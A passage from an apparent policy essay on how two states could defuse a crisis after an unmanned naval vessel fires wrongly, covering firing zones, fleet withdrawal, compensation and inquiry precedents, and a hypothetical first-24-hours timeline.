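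A promise to fire only inside an announced zone is one of the few that the owner of an opaque weapon can make with some confidence. Like the timer, a simple rule can block the fire command whenever the vessel is outside the zone or has lost its satellite position. The rule doesn't prevent a wrongful shot inside the zone, and announcing the zone can provoke a dispute. In 2013, China announced an air defense identification zone covering islands that Japan controls, and other governments took it as a territorial claim.

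Withdrawal is probably the strongest of the six, but only if it covers everything with the same fault. Suppose 30 vessels each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance per day of firing wrongly. The chance of at least one such shot in 30 days is about 59%. Withdrawing only the vessel that fired lowers it to 58%. If the navy also runs the same recognition model on its aircraft, withdrawing all 30 vessels still leaves the fault in service, and the rival could not see this.

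Withdrawal can also be persuasive evidence of intent. In the earlier example, the caller was 85% sure from the strike alone that someone had ordered it. Suppose an innocent government would withdraw its fleet 80% of the time, while one that had ordered the attack to drive others out of the area would do so only 10% of the time. Withdrawal should then reduce the caller's suspicion to 41%, a bigger drop than the technical records in that example produced, except those that were very hard to forge. But if the attacker wanted only a single strike, it would withdraw just as readily as an innocent government, and suspicion would stay at 85%.

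The victim could abuse this measure too. If one incident stops patrols for months, a rival has a reason to provoke one. The agreement could weaken that incentive by letting crewed ships replace the unmanned ones at once, which would cost more but leave no gap in patrols.

Space law has a useful precedent for compensation. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris across northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. Neither government had to settle whose mistake had caused the crash. A similar rule might have spared the United States and Iran eight years of argument over the Vincennes.

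A recorder helps only if both sides can get to it. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Soviet Union recovered the airliner's flight recorders and kept them secret until 1992. The log fingerprints described earlier would show that records existed but would not force anyone to hand them over. A recorder capsule that floats free when a vessel sinks, like those on many merchant ships, would give both navies a chance to find it.

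Joint inquiries have a better record than recent refusals to hold them suggest. In October 1904, Russian warships sailing to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. They killed two fishermen, and Britain prepared its fleet for war. Within about a week, the two governments agreed to an international commission of five admirals, including one from each side. The commission reported four months later that there had been no torpedo boats and that the firing was unjustified, but it avoided condemning the Russian admiral's competence or humanity. Russia paid about £66,000. The agreement to hold an inquiry ended the danger of war long before the findings came out, which suggests that an inquiry may help even if it never identifies a cause.

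### The first 24 hours

Suppose the two states in the patrol-boat case had an agreement with these provisions. At 2:00 a.m. the unmanned vessel fires on the patrol boat. The owner's duty officer sees the fire command on his screen and orders all 30 vessels to stop firing and turn for home. Twenty-seven have confirmed the order by 2:10, and three have not replied.

At 2:20 he sends a message over the incident channel giving the time and place of the shot, the order he has issued, and the last known positions of the three silent vessels. He adds that their permission to fire will expire by 8:00. He does not call the shooting an accident, because nobody has yet checked whether someone ordered it. Admitting that three armed vessels are out of contact is embarrassing, but it lets the other navy keep its rescue boats away from them.

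The other navy can start checking the message within minutes by radar, which should show the nearest vessels turning away. If one of the silent vessels keeps approaching, the agreement allows the navy to disable it, and this does not count as an attack. This is a much easier concession than it would be for a crewed ship, because nobody is aboard.

By 6:00, officials have reviewed the orders and questioned the commanders, and the leader of the state that owns the vessel calls the other leader. He can now say that nobody selected or approved the target, that he does not know why the vessel fired, and that no system using the same software will return until the two governments agree on terms. He can keep that promise whatever the engineers find. If the other leader refuses the call, the written message and the departing vessels still provide some reassurance.

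By noon, the 27 vessels have traveled at 12 knots for nearly ten hours and are almost 120 miles away. Observers from a third country board the vessel that fired and seal its recorder. The owner gives up examining the original first, which will slow its repairs, but its engineers can work from a copy.

By 2:00 the next morning, there has been no second attack. If the caller thinks a government that ordered the first strike would have had a 50% chance of attacking again within a day, the lack of a second attack lowers the caller's suspicion from 41% to about 26%. The true figure should be somewhat higher, because a hostile government that had withdrawn its fleet would be less likely to attack again so soon. The two governments announce an inquiry and a payment to the families, but say nothing about the cause.

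This could fail if another patrol boat fires back before the 2:20 message arrives, or hits a crewed ship nearby. By morning, crowds might be demanding that the victim's government retaliate. A hostile state could also use the quiet day to prepare a larger attack, so the victim would be sensible to raise its readiness. The owner might see that as preparation for revenge. The agreement could list defensive steps that the victim may take without explaining them, such as sending ships out of port, and others that it must announce, such as moving missile units toward the coast.
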